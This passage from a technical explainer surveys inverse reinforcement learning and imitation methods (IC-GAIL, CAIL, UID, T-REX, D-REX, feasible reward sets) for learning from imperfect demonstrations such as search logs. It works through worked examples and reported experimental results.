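IC-GAIL leaves the recorded behaviour unchanged and mixes poor behaviour into the generator's side of the comparison. In the example, the generator's choices would make up 40% of the mixture and the unskilled users' choices the other 60%. If the generator opens the guide with probability $p$, the mixture matches the log when $0.4p + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.60$, so $p$ is again 0.9. This avoids relying on a classifier's predictions, but the generator learns more slowly because its choices are only part of the mixture. Wu and colleagues therefore set its share to 0.7 in their experiments, even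 though the true share of optimal behaviour was about a third.

The experiments tested both methods on five simulated robot tasks, with equal amounts of data from an optimal policy and two partly trained ones. A classifier, used in place of human labellers, scored 20% of the actions. On a scale where random behaviour earns 0 and optimal behaviour earns 1, weighted GAIL trained only on the scored actions reached about 0.2 in one walking task and at least 0.4 in the others. IC-GAIL also used the unscored actions and came close to optimal in four of the five tasks.

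An ordinary log has no confidence scores, and people who add them afterwards are giving explicit feedback. Wu and colleagues found that both methods coped well with random noise in the scores, but human labellers may make the same errors as one another. If they find the advert as convincing as users do, it will get a high score no matter how many the operator hires.

### Scores without labellers

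*Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces labellers with a rule that gives a robot's movement a high score if it heads roughly straight for the target. The researchers set how far the movement may deviate, and a limit of between 20 and 60 degrees worked best. The scores raised the success rate of the underlying algorithm by 40.3% on average.

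Bu and colleagues also compared the two ways of using scores. 2IWIL weights the recorded behaviour by its score, so an action with a score of zero has no effect on the learned reward. IC-GAIL's approach gives such an action a negative reward, which they found matched people's intentions better. An operator might also want to give clicks on misleading adverts a negative reward, since ignoring those clicks doesn't teach a policy to avoid the adverts.

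The rule is of little use for a search log because it applies only to tasks that involve moving in a straight line and requires knowing where the target is. A search engine's operator would first need to know what each user was looking for, which is what the inference is supposed to find out.

Another option is to use scores from a related setting. Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, considered cases such as having scored demonstrations for a simulated robot but only unscored ones for a real robot. They trained a model to describe both robots' behaviour with the same features, so that a predictor trained on the simulation could score the real demonstrations. A search engine might similarly learn from a help desk that records which problems it solved. But situations and actions in one service would need counterparts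 in the other, and the help desk probably had to ask customers whether their problems were solved.

### Learning the weights from a few rankings

CAIL, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, needs no scores. It learns a weight $w$ for each recorded action from a small number of trajectories that someone has ranked. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the imitation model, which in their experiments was AIRL. CAIL solves two problems, one inside the other:

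$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{imitation}}(\theta, w), \qquad w^* = \arg\min_w L_{\text{ranking}}(\theta^*(w)).$$

The imitation loss measures how badly the model copies the weighted data. The ranking loss measures how badly the learned reward orders the ranked trajectories. Training repeats three shorter steps because solving the inner problem completely for every change of weights would be slow.

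1. Take a trial step of imitation learning with the current weights.
2. Check how the resulting reward orders the ranked trajectories, and adjust the weights to reduce any errors.
3. Return to the model as it was before the trial, and take a real step with the new weights.

Suppose the operator knows only that one session, which ended at the guide, was better than another, which ended at the advert. If imitating a group of advert clicks gives the worse session the higher reward, CAIL reduces the weight of those clicks, even though nobody has ranked the sessions they came from.

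One test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The 200 demonstrations came from five policies that ranged from worse than random to nearly optimal, and Zhang and colleagues ranked ten of the demonstrations. Returns are negative because the reward function penalizes energy use and distance from the target.

| Method | Extra information | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Best available policy | The true reward | −4.3 |
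| CAIL | Ranking of 10 demonstrations | −7.8 |
| 2IWIL | Scores for 10 demonstrations | −23.1 |
| AIRL | None | −25.9 |
| IC-GAIL | Scores for 10 demonstrations | −55.4 |
| GAIL | None | −60.9 |

The comparison with 2IWIL and IC-GAIL is somewhat unfair, because Zhang and colleagues made up the confidence scores these methods need by spacing the ranked demonstrations evenly between 0 and 1. With the four-legged robot, CAIL's lead over 2IWIL could have been due to chance ($p = 0.14$).

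With only two of the 200 demonstrations ranked, CAIL achieved a return of −8.0 on the arm, about the same as with all 200 ranked. This may be because the five policies behaved so differently that one comparison was enough to show which kinds of movement were better. User sessions are less likely to fall into such clear groups.

Ranking two sessions would take an operator almost no effort, though it would still be explicit feedback. Ranking them correctly is harder. Zhang and colleagues ranked demonstrations by their true returns, but an operator doesn't know these, and successful and failed sessions can look identical. CAIL has no safeguard against a wrong ranking, because it chooses weights that agree with the ranking it receives.

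### Treating the whole log as unlabelled

Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tried to do without scores and rankings altogether. Ordinary adversarial training treats all recorded behaviour as good. Their method, UID, assumes instead that a fraction $\kappa$ of the recorded behaviour resembles what the generator currently does, and trains the discriminator to give high scores only to the rest. If an action makes up a share $p_H$ of the log and $p_G$ of the generator's behaviour, the discriminator that optimises their objective is

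$$D = 1 - \kappa\,\frac{p_G}{p_H},$$

or zero if this is negative.

The reasoning is that a generator behaves badly at the start of training, so the recorded behaviour it resembles is probably bad too. Suppose the generator opens the guide 30% of the time and the advert 70% of the time, while users in the log open them 60% and 40% of the time. With $\kappa = 0.5$, UID's discriminator outputs 0.75 for the guide and 0.13 for the advert, whereas GAIL's would output 0.67 and 0.36. UID therefore pushes the generator harder towards the guide.

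The effect fades as training continues. When the generator opens the guide 60% of the time, UID's discriminator outputs 0.5 for both actions, and the push disappears. Wang and colleagues proved that training reaches its optimum only when the generator reproduces the whole mixture, including the bad demonstrations. They describe the generator as learning from the good demonstrations first and gradually covering the others. An operator would want to stop training before it starts covering the others, but the log doesn't show when that happens.

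In simulated walking and running tasks, UID improved the average score by 8% to 52% in all 12 comparisons with the adversarial methods it extends. Wang and colleagues also tested it on ten recordings of people steering a robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, only three of which they considered optimal. UID did better than the four other methods they tried.

UID can run on an ordinary log, but someone has to choose $\kappa$. Wang and colleagues found that 0.7 usually worked best, which they could tell because they knew the true reward in their simulations. The method also assumes that poor behaviour looks like that of an untrained generator. This is reasonable for a robot that flails, but less so for users, whose mistakes often follow a pattern.

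### Learning a reward from rankings

All the methods so far imitate, so at best they combine the good parts of the recorded behaviour. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, can do better than any behaviour in the data. It looks for a reward that explains why some trajectories rank above others. If $R(\tau)$ is the total learned reward of a trajectory, the model's probability that $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$ is

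$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_j)}{\exp R(\tau_i) + \exp R(\tau_j)}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, applied to whole trajectories. Training adjusts the reward to make the given rankings as probable as possible, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise this reward. To get more training data from a few demonstrations, T-REX compares short extracts and assumes that an extract from a better trajectory is usually better too.

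For example, suppose that in three sessions, ranked from worst to best, users rewrote the query four, three and two times. A reward of −1 for each rewrite explains this order. It also predicts that a session with no rewrites would be better than all three, although the data contains no such session.

Extrapolation can also go wrong. If the better sessions happened to involve opening more pages, a reward of 1 for each page opened would explain the ranking equally well, and a policy that maximised it would open hundreds of pages. The next section covers a proof that ranking methods can stay wrong.

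Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained game-playing programs. They ranked the demonstrations by their true scores but hid the scores from the algorithm.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
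| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. With demonstrations from human novices, again ranked by true score, it beat the best human in three of five games.

A high score doesn't always mean the learned reward was right. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the scores of new games poorly, but the policy did well because it learned to score points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward ended up higher for long games that neither side clearly won.

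The rankings don't need to be perfect. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX still worked well with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. Their majority judgements were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

But T-REX may need many rankings. In Zhang and colleagues' robot-arm task, its return was −83.7 with two ranked demonstrations and −27.2 with all 200 ranked. AIRL, without any rankings, did slightly better than T-REX did with all 200.

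A log records when each session took place, but not which sessions were better. Ranking them by clicks or rewritten queries would assume much of what the operator wants to find out. In another test, Brown and colleagues ranked demonstrations from a program in training by time alone, assuming that later attempts were better. In most cases, the results were about as good as with true rankings.

Time order is the only ranking in this section that an ordinary log already contains, and it could work if users get better at searching. But the program in the experiment was training on the true reward, so its behaviour changed because it was learning to get more of that reward. People's behaviour also changes because they start to want different things, lower their expectations, pick up bad habits or adapt to a redesigned site.

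### Creating rankings by adding noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a four-step method that creates its own rankings. It is based on the idea that making a competent policy more random should make it worse.

1. Clone the recorded behaviour to get a policy $\pi_{\text{clone}}$.
2. Generate new trajectories with different amounts of noise $\epsilon$, using the policy
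$$\pi_\epsilon(a \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s) + \epsilon\,U(a),$$
where $U$ chooses uniformly at random.
3. Rank the trajectories by noise, with the least noisy ones at the top.
4. Apply T-REX to this ranking.

Features that become rarer as noise increases tend to get a positive reward, and features that become more common tend to get a negative one. Features that stay equally common get a reward near zero.

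Brown and colleagues explain why an artificial ranking can reduce reward ambiguity. A constant reward gives trajectories of equal length the same total, so any strict ranking of them rules it out. Each comparison excludes some of the remaining rewards. If the comparisons were independent random constraints, each would halve the set of possible rewards on average, so seven would remove more than 99% of it. Real comparisons are not independent and random, and noisy versions of one policy may repeat much of the same information.

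They also proved a condition under which a learned reward is guaranteed to produce a better policy than the demonstrator's:

$$J^* - J_{\text{demo}} > d + \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $J^*$ is the best possible return, $J_{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstrator's return, $\delta$ is the largest error in the reward for any state, and $d$ measures how far the learned policy's behaviour is from optimal. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 1, so the condition holds when the demonstrator's return is more than $1 + d$ below the best possible return. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat if the learned reward is accurate. An operator can't check the condition, because every quantity in it except $\gamma$ depends on the true reward or the optimal policy.

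D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated robot tasks and Atari games, counting the best of three training runs. For example, a single recording of a running robot scored 187.7, and D-REX's policy scored 972.9. Its average lead over the best demonstration was 39% in the Atari games, excluding Q*bert, where it exploited a known loophole. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

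Later work criticised the assumption that performance falls steadily with noise. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) estimates how performance changes with noise instead of assuming only that less noise is better. It reports results 87.5% better than D-REX's on average across three robot tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that the assumption may fail in more complex settings, and that D-REX treats all the original demonstrations as equally good.

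Zhang and colleagues found a case where both methods did badly. Some of the demonstrations in their robot-arm task were worse than random, so adding noise did not reliably make them worse. D-REX's return was −78.1, and the later method's was −70.0. In a task where a simulated arm moved a bottle around an obstacle, both methods failed all 100 attempts, while plain AIRL succeeded 87 times.

D-REX needs no labels, but it must run noisy policies and observe the results. A log alone doesn't contain those results, because it records only what users did. An operator would need a simulator that predicts what the search engine shows after each random action. This is easier than simulating users, since the operator runs the search engine. For an AI assistant, however, replies to random messages would be of little use.

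### Estimating each user's expertise

Many logs record which sessions belong to the same user, but none of the methods discussed so far uses this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) infers each demonstrator's skill together with a shared reward, without scores or rankings. It extends maximum-entropy IRL to allow for two kinds of suboptimality: random variation in a demonstrator's actions, and a bias in the reward the demonstrator seems to pursue.

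The first part amounts to giving each user $i$ a separate reliability $\beta_i$ in the Boltzmann formula, so that $P_i(a \mid s)$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta_i\,Q(s,a))$. All users share the same $Q$. Suppose Ann chooses result A over B 90% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, while Ben makes the same choices 60% and 55% of the time.

| User | A over B (log-odds) | B over C (log-odds) | Ratio |
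|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2.20 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
| Ben | 0.41 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

We cannot separate a user's reliability from the gap in value using that user's choices alone. But both users' choices imply that the first gap is twice as large as the second, and Ann's log-odds are about 5.4 times Ben's in both cases. The simplest explanation is that they want the same thing and Ann is about 5.4 times as reliable.

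Knowing both users' reliabilities lets the algorithm learn more from Ann. The information that one choice between A and B gives about the gap is then proportional to $\beta_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is user $i$'s reliability and $p_i$ is their probability of choosing A. One of Ann's choices therefore gives about as much information as 11 of Ben's. Pooling everyone's clicks would ignore this difference.

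An ordinary log can supply what the calculation needs if users have accounts and each user makes enough choices. The assumption of a shared reward is harder to satisfy. Demonstrators who control the same robot usually have the same task, but Ben may click on different results because he is searching on behalf of his children as well as himself. The model would treat his varied interests as carelessness and give his choices less weight. Allowing each user a personal bias helps only if the bias can be distinguished from what the user wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

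*Imitating the Imperfect* also infers different levels of expertise from mixed data, and presents this as an advantage over D-REX, which creates the differences artificially.

### When most sessions share the same mistake

Suppose that 70% of visits to the page end at the misleading advert and 30% at the guide, although every user wants the guide. The table shows which of the two each method would favour.

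| Method | Extra information or assumption | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL and AIRL | None | Advert |
| 2IWIL and IC-GAIL | Accurate confidence scores | Guide |
| CAIL | One correctly ranked pair of sessions | Guide |
| UID | Mistakes look like untrained behaviour | Advert |
| T-REX | Correct rankings | Guide |
| T-REX with time order | Users improve with practice | Guide, if they do |
| D-REX | Noise makes behaviour worse | Advert |
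| Expertise estimation | Users share a reward and none is worse than random | Advert |

UID fails because an untrained generator doesn't make the users' mistake. If it chooses at random, it opens each item half the time. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the discriminator outputs 0.64 for the advert and 0.17 for the guide, so training pushes the generator towards the advert from the start.

Wang and colleagues' experiments are more favourable to UID, which stayed ahead of GAIL even when only a sixth of the demonstrations were optimal. But the poor demonstrations came from three different partly trained or noisy policies, not from people repeating one mistake. In the same test, a rival method that takes its weights from its own learned policy did worse than plain cloning once less than a quarter of the data was optimal. Wang and colleagues explain that such a method can drift towards the poor demonstrations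 when most demonstrations are poor.

D-REX ranks the sessions backwards, putting the least noisy at the top even though adding noise makes the behaviour better. The cloned policy opens the guide 30% of the time, and a completely random one opens it 50% of the time. The advert becomes rarer as noise increases, so D-REX gives it a positive reward.

Estimates of users' expertise can reflect consistency rather than skill. Suppose three quarters of users open the advert 90% of the time, and the other quarter open the guide 90% of the time. Together they produce the 70–30 split. If reliability can't be negative, the model has to treat one of the groups as choosing at random. Treating the smaller group this way fits the log better, so the fitted model assigns a high value to the advert and no skill to the only users who reliably find the guide.

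The operator could avoid this with outside knowledge of who is skilled. For example, it might know that some accounts belong to plumbers and assume their choices are reliable. No one would have to rate anything, but the method would only work if the plumbers wanted the same page as everyone else.

Time order can also overcome the majority. Suppose new users open the advert 80% of the time and experienced users 60% of the time, with equal numbers of visits from each. Pair a random visit by a new user with one by an experienced user, and rank the experienced user's visit higher. In 32% of pairs the new user opens the advert and the experienced user opens the guide. In 12% it is the other way round, and in the rest both make the same choice. The reward that best fits these rankings values the guide more than the advert by

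$$\ln\frac{0.32}{0.12} = 0.98,$$

even though most users in both groups open the advert. But if users gradually get into the habit of opening whatever is on top, so that the advert's share rises from 60% to 80%, the same calculation favours the advert by 0.98.

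## Sets of rewards consistent with several imperfect demonstrators

The methods so far each return one reward, and many return the wrong one when most users share a mistake. An operator can instead keep every reward that the log doesn't rule out. For each user, the operator sets a limit $\epsilon$ on how suboptimal that user's behaviour can be. The rewards under which the user stays within this limit form the user's feasible reward set. If all users want the same thing and the limits are right, the true reward is in every user's set, so the operator can keep only the intersection of the sets.

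This approach needs no model of how people make mistakes. It allows for haste, habit and false beliefs, as long as they don't reduce the user's reward by more than $\epsilon$. However, the operator has to know $\epsilon$, which is difficult to determine.

### Occupancy measures and linear constraints

An occupancy measure records how much of a user's time goes to each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

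$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The term in braces is 1 if the user takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values of $d$ add up to 1. With $\gamma=0.5$, the first step gets half the weight and all later steps together get the other half. For the user who opens an article from a results list and then stays on it, $d$ is therefore 0.5 for opening the article and 0.5 for staying on it. GAIL trains a policy to match the same quantity.

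Multiplying each reward by its share of time and adding up gives $r\cdot d$, which is the user's expected return times $1-\gamma$. Suboptimality is then a simple difference:

$$\text{SubOpt}(r,d) = \max_{d'} r\cdot d' - r\cdot d,$$

where $d'$ ranges over every occupancy measure that some policy could produce.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, turn this into linear constraints. A reward $r$ belongs to the joint set if there is a number $v(s)$ for each state such that

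$$
\begin{aligned}
v(s) &\ge r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') &&\text{for every state and action,}\\
(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s) - r\cdot d_k &\le \epsilon_k &&\text{for every user } k.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The first line forces $v(s)$ to be at least the best return available from $s$. The second requires each user to come within $\epsilon_k$ of that return. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1 over all states and actions. Without a fixed scale, dividing every reward by a million would make every user look almost optimal.

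Because all the constraints are linear, standard software can search the set efficiently if the operator can list the states and knows the transition probabilities.

### A three-option example

Suppose a results page offers a repair guide, a video and a forum, and only the guide helps, so the true reward is (1, 0, 0). Cara splits her visits evenly between the guide and the video, and Dan splits his between the guide and the forum. Each earns an average of 0.5 per visit when the maximum is 1, so $\epsilon=0.5$ exactly matches each user's shortfall.

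| Reward for guide, video, forum | Cara's suboptimality | Dan's suboptimality | In the joint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Cara's behaviour alone doesn't rule out that only the video matters, and Dan's alone doesn't rule out that only the forum matters. Together, their behaviour rules out both possibilities, even though neither is a skilled user.

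The constraints are still weak. Cara's limit has an effect only if the forum is the best option. It then requires $r_3-(1-r_3)/2\le0.5$, so the forum can be worth at most 2/3. Dan's behaviour caps the video at 2/3 in the same way. Each cap removes a ninth of the possible rewards, and the guide isn't the best option in four sevenths of those that remain.

The reward (0, 1/2, 1/2) remains in the set because Cara and Dan each spend half their visits on something that has positive value under it. More users like them would not exclude it, since a thousand copies of Cara impose the same constraint as one. A user who opens the guide a share $p$ of the time falls $p/2$ short of the maximum under this false reward and $1-p$ short under the true one. A limit on the shortfall can exclude the false reward and keep the true one only if $p$ is more than 2/3, which would take a noticeably better user than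 Cara or Dan.

### Less skilled users alongside an optimal one

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an easier case, in which one demonstrator is known to be optimal and the others have known limits. They give the example of a racing team that employs both professional drivers and trainees.

In their simplest case, the optimal demonstrator takes action 1, a less skilled one takes action 2, and the two behave identically afterwards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal demonstrator shows that $r_1\ge r_2$. If the other's suboptimality is at most 0.5, then also

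$$r_1-r_2\le0.5.$$

This removes a quarter of the rewards that optimal behaviour alone would allow, and 81% with a limit of 0.1. The less skilled demonstrator puts a maximum on the difference, which optimal behaviour alone can't do. The method doesn't need to assume that errors follow the Boltzmann formula.

The extra demonstrators narrow the set of rewards only where they do something that the optimal one doesn't. They also constrain the reward less where mistakes are rare. If someone makes a mistake on 10% of visits to a page and loses at most 0.05 overall, each mistake could still lose them up to 0.5. Poiani and colleagues proved that estimating the smaller set takes at least as many observations as with the optimal demonstrator alone, and can take many more when the others choose some actions rarely.

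A search log might contain near-experts, but it doesn't show which users they are. The next question is therefore what a group of imperfect users can reveal when none of them is optimal.

### Recovery without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues measure success against an ideal user with occupancy measure $d^*$, who is absent from the data. Their measure, the gap, is the largest suboptimality of this user's behaviour under any reward in the joint set. If the gap is zero, the ideal behaviour is optimal under every reward in the set, though perhaps tied with other behaviour. They proved two upper limits on the gap, both of which assume that the stated $\epsilon_k$ are large enough not to exclude the true reward.

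One limit depends on how close the users come to the ideal:

$$\text{Gap}\le\min_{(d,\epsilon)}\big\{\lVert d-d^*\rVert_1+\epsilon\big\}.$$

The minimum is taken over individual users and weighted averages of them. The distance $\lVert d-d^*\rVert_1$ adds up the differences in time spent on each action. If a user behaves ideally 95% of the time, the distance is 0.1, and with $\epsilon=0.05$ the gap is at most 0.15. For Cara and Dan the formula gives a bound of 1.5, which is useless because no gap can exceed 1. Their actual gap is 2/3.

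The other result needs no user close to the ideal. Take a false reward $\tilde r$ under which the ideal user falls more than $\delta$ short. The theorem requires some user $k$, and some reward $r'$ that does make the ideal behaviour optimal, such that

$$\tilde r\cdot(d^*-d_k) > r'\cdot(d^*-d_k), \qquad \epsilon_k-\delta\le r'\cdot(d^*-d_k)\le\epsilon_k.$$

The ideal user therefore earns over $\epsilon_k-\delta$ more than user $k$, even under the false reward. User $k$ is then more than $\delta+(\epsilon_k-\delta)=\epsilon_k$ short of the best possible, which exceeds the limit and excludes $\tilde r$. If every such false reward meets this condition for some user, the gap is at most $\delta$. Users with different narrow skills can therefore jointly guarantee this bound even when none of them could alone.

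The condition is much harder to satisfy than this description suggests. Under the false reward (0, 1, 0), the ideal user earns nothing and so can't earn more than anyone else. The condition therefore fails whoever the other users are, even though Dan's limit excludes this reward. The same is true of any reward placed entirely on actions that the ideal user never takes. The theorem explains how coverage can help, but the experiments are better evidence of how much it helps.

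### Why a single best fit can stay wrong

Kim and colleagues also proved, by constructing small examples, that maximum-entropy and ranking methods can keep a large error when the feasible set is almost exactly right.

Suppose there are two options and the first is better. One good user chooses it 99% of the time, and two careless users always choose the second. With $\beta=1$ for everyone, the maximum entropy estimate depends on the first option's overall share, 33%, and favours the second option by 0.71. With limits of 0.01 for the good user and 1 for each careless user, the careless users' limits exclude no rewards, while the good user's limit rules out any reward that favours the second option by more than about 0.01. Maximum entropy can assume that the careless users are less reliable, but a large enough number of them still makes the estimate wrong. At $\beta=0.01$, 125 of them make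 it favour the second option by at least 0.5.

Most of the feasible-set method's advantage here comes from the operator specifying which user to trust. The proof covers maximum-entropy methods that fix each user's $\beta$ beforehand, but not *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, which estimates skill from the data. That method also fails when most users consistently make the same mistake.

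T-REX and D-REX can infer the wrong reward even when every ranking is correct. In the counterexample for rankings, there are three options, and the first is best. One user always chooses the first option, two users choose the first 5% of the time and the second 95% of the time, and a fourth always chooses the third. The rankings place each of the first three users above the fourth. In two of these three comparisons, the higher-ranked user mostly chooses the second option, so a reward of 1 for that option gives the rankings a joint probability of 26%, compared with 19% for the true reward. If the rewards must add up to 1, the best fit assigns all of the reward to the second option.

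The missing comparisons cause this error. Ranking the first user above the two in the middle would correct it, but adding more copies of the existing rankings would not. A large set of accurate comparisons can therefore still produce the wrong reward if it compares the wrong people.

### Choosing one reward from the set

A search engine can't optimise a whole set of rewards at once. The set also always includes the uninformative constant reward. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward in the set that most favours the users over a baseline policy that is assumed to be much worse:

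$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r}\; r\cdot(\bar d-d_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\bar d$ is the users' average occupancy measure. If no obvious baseline exists, they suggest one that acts at random. For Cara and Dan, the average is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and random choice gives 1/3 each. The rule therefore puts all the reward on the guide, which is correct. Simply counting their clicks would have identified the guide too.

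The operator can also require that actions nobody took be worse than the best available action by some margin, or that one user outperform another by a stated amount. The second constraint excludes constant rewards, but a log doesn't contain the comparison between users that it needs.

The main experiment used a 20×20 grid with 20 portals as shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator took the best route it could using only the portals it knew. In one version, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The table shows how suboptimal the ideal behaviour is under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower values are better.

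| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is more relevant to ordinary users because none of its demonstrators was close to optimal. Adding narrowly skilled demonstrators reduced the feasible-set method's error by almost 90% but barely reduced the maximum entropy method's error.

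Two features of the test favour the new method. Maximum-entropy IRL normally scales rewards to fit how reliable people are, but here the rewards had to add up to 1 with $\beta$ fixed at 1, which may have handicapped it. The measure is also lenient, because a constant reward would score a perfect 0. The selection rule avoids constant rewards when possible, but a low score still doesn't show how clearly the learned reward separates good routes from bad ones.

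A second experiment doesn't have that weakness. Kim and colleagues adapted the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, by replacing the exact constraints with penalties during training. The task was to answer arithmetic questions with a sequence of calls to five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers tested whether the trained model scored a correct sequence above one with a single wrong tool name. A constant reward would get 50% on this test.

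The feasible-set method averaged 70.2%, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, which is worse than chance. But only the feasible-set method received an example of failure, a baseline answer in which every tool name was "unknown", so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the limits.

In both experiments, the demonstrators lacked knowledge in different places, and each mistake was either a missed shortcut or an obvious blank. Users who all click on the same misleading advert provide no such complementary evidence.

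### Testing rewards when there are too many states

The feasible set is harder to estimate when the environment is large. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) proved that any algorithm able to learn the set to arbitrary accuracy may need to observe the user's choice in every state at least once, even when a few known features determine the rewards and transitions. A search engine's log may therefore be insufficient, because no log covers every combination of query and results page.

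The proof compares a user who takes the same action in every state with one who deviates in a single state. Let $\theta$ be the reward for the usual action, and let the other action be worth 0. If both users are optimal, the first user's behaviour is compatible with any $\theta$ from 0 to 1, but the second's only with $\theta=0$. An observer who misses the state where the second user deviates would therefore infer the whole interval from 0 to 1 instead of $\theta=0$.

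Tolerating some suboptimality makes the problem much less serious in this example. With 1,000 equally likely states and a limit of 0.1, the first user's behaviour allows values from −0.1 to 1, and the second's allows values from −0.1001 to 1. The theorem still applies because it requires arbitrary accuracy, but an operator wouldn't notice such a small difference.

Lazzati and colleagues propose grading rewards instead of sorting them into compatible and incompatible. Suppose a diner who is assumed to choose optimally picks a muffin over cake. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, and another gives 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so the feasible set excludes both. But the diner's choice is suboptimal by only 0.01 under the first reward and by 1 under the second, and the size of this gap can serve as each reward's grade.

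Their algorithm checks whether a single candidate reward's grade is acceptable, so it doesn't have to describe the infinite set. An operator could use it to check a proposed measure, such as the number of pages opened, against users' behaviour. In large environments with suitable features, the amount of exploration the algorithm needs doesn't depend on the number of states, but it does have to try actions and observe the results. The version that works from recorded data alone covers only environments small enough to list, and it has to allow for the unknown results of actions that nobody took.

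### Who supplies the limit?

A log doesn't contain $\epsilon$, so the operator has to choose it. The example of Cara and Dan, whose true suboptimality is 0.5, shows what happens when the operator chooses the wrong value.

| Limit for both users | Does the true reward (1, 0, 0) survive? | What else survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Every possible reward |
| 0.5 | Yes | Rewards with the video and forum each at most 2/3 |
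| 0.25 | No | Includes (0, 1/2, 1/2) and the constant reward |
| 0 | No | Only the constant reward |

Setting the limit too high keeps rewards that the data could have ruled out, but the true reward is excluded if the limit is too low. A limit of 0.25 excludes the true reward and keeps one that gives the guide no value. The selection rule would still favour the guide, since it would choose (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). But the constant reward satisfies every limit, so the set never becomes empty and the operator gets no warning that the limit is too low.

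Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown. They suggest starting with large values and gradually reducing them while monitoring performance on separate validation data, but a log contains no direct measure of performance. In their grid experiment, they set the limit to 0.1 for every demonstrator, whether it knew one portal or all 20.

Poiani and colleagues show how to calculate a limit from other knowledge, but the results are often too loose to use. Suppose a user wants the same thing as the optimal demonstrator but discounts the future at 0.90 instead of 0.95. With rewards between 0 and 1, their formula allows a loss of

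$$\frac{2\times|0.95-0.90|}{(1-0.95)(1-0.90)}=20,$$

which is the largest loss possible, so the limit excludes nothing. For false beliefs about what follows an action, the formula becomes equally useless once the probabilities are off by about 1.3 percentage points. A tighter limit is available if the user's choices are close to the optimal demonstrator's in every state, but checking that requires an optimal demonstrator.

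Advertising auctions provide evidence about how suboptimal real people are. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) used Microsoft's auction logs to infer how much a click was worth to each advertiser. They measured regret, which is how much less an advertiser earned than the best single bid would have earned over the whole period. They kept every combination of value and regret that could explain the bids, rather than fixing a limit on regret. They found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their estimated value. Nobody could check the estimates, because the logs didn't contain the true values.

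Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested this approach on 120 people whose values they had assigned. Groups of five bid against one another for 25 minutes, with an auction every second. In the second half, after people had had time to learn, those with the highest value missed out on less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value missed out on more than 50%. The low-value bidders apparently bid too much because they kept trying to win auctions they should have lost.

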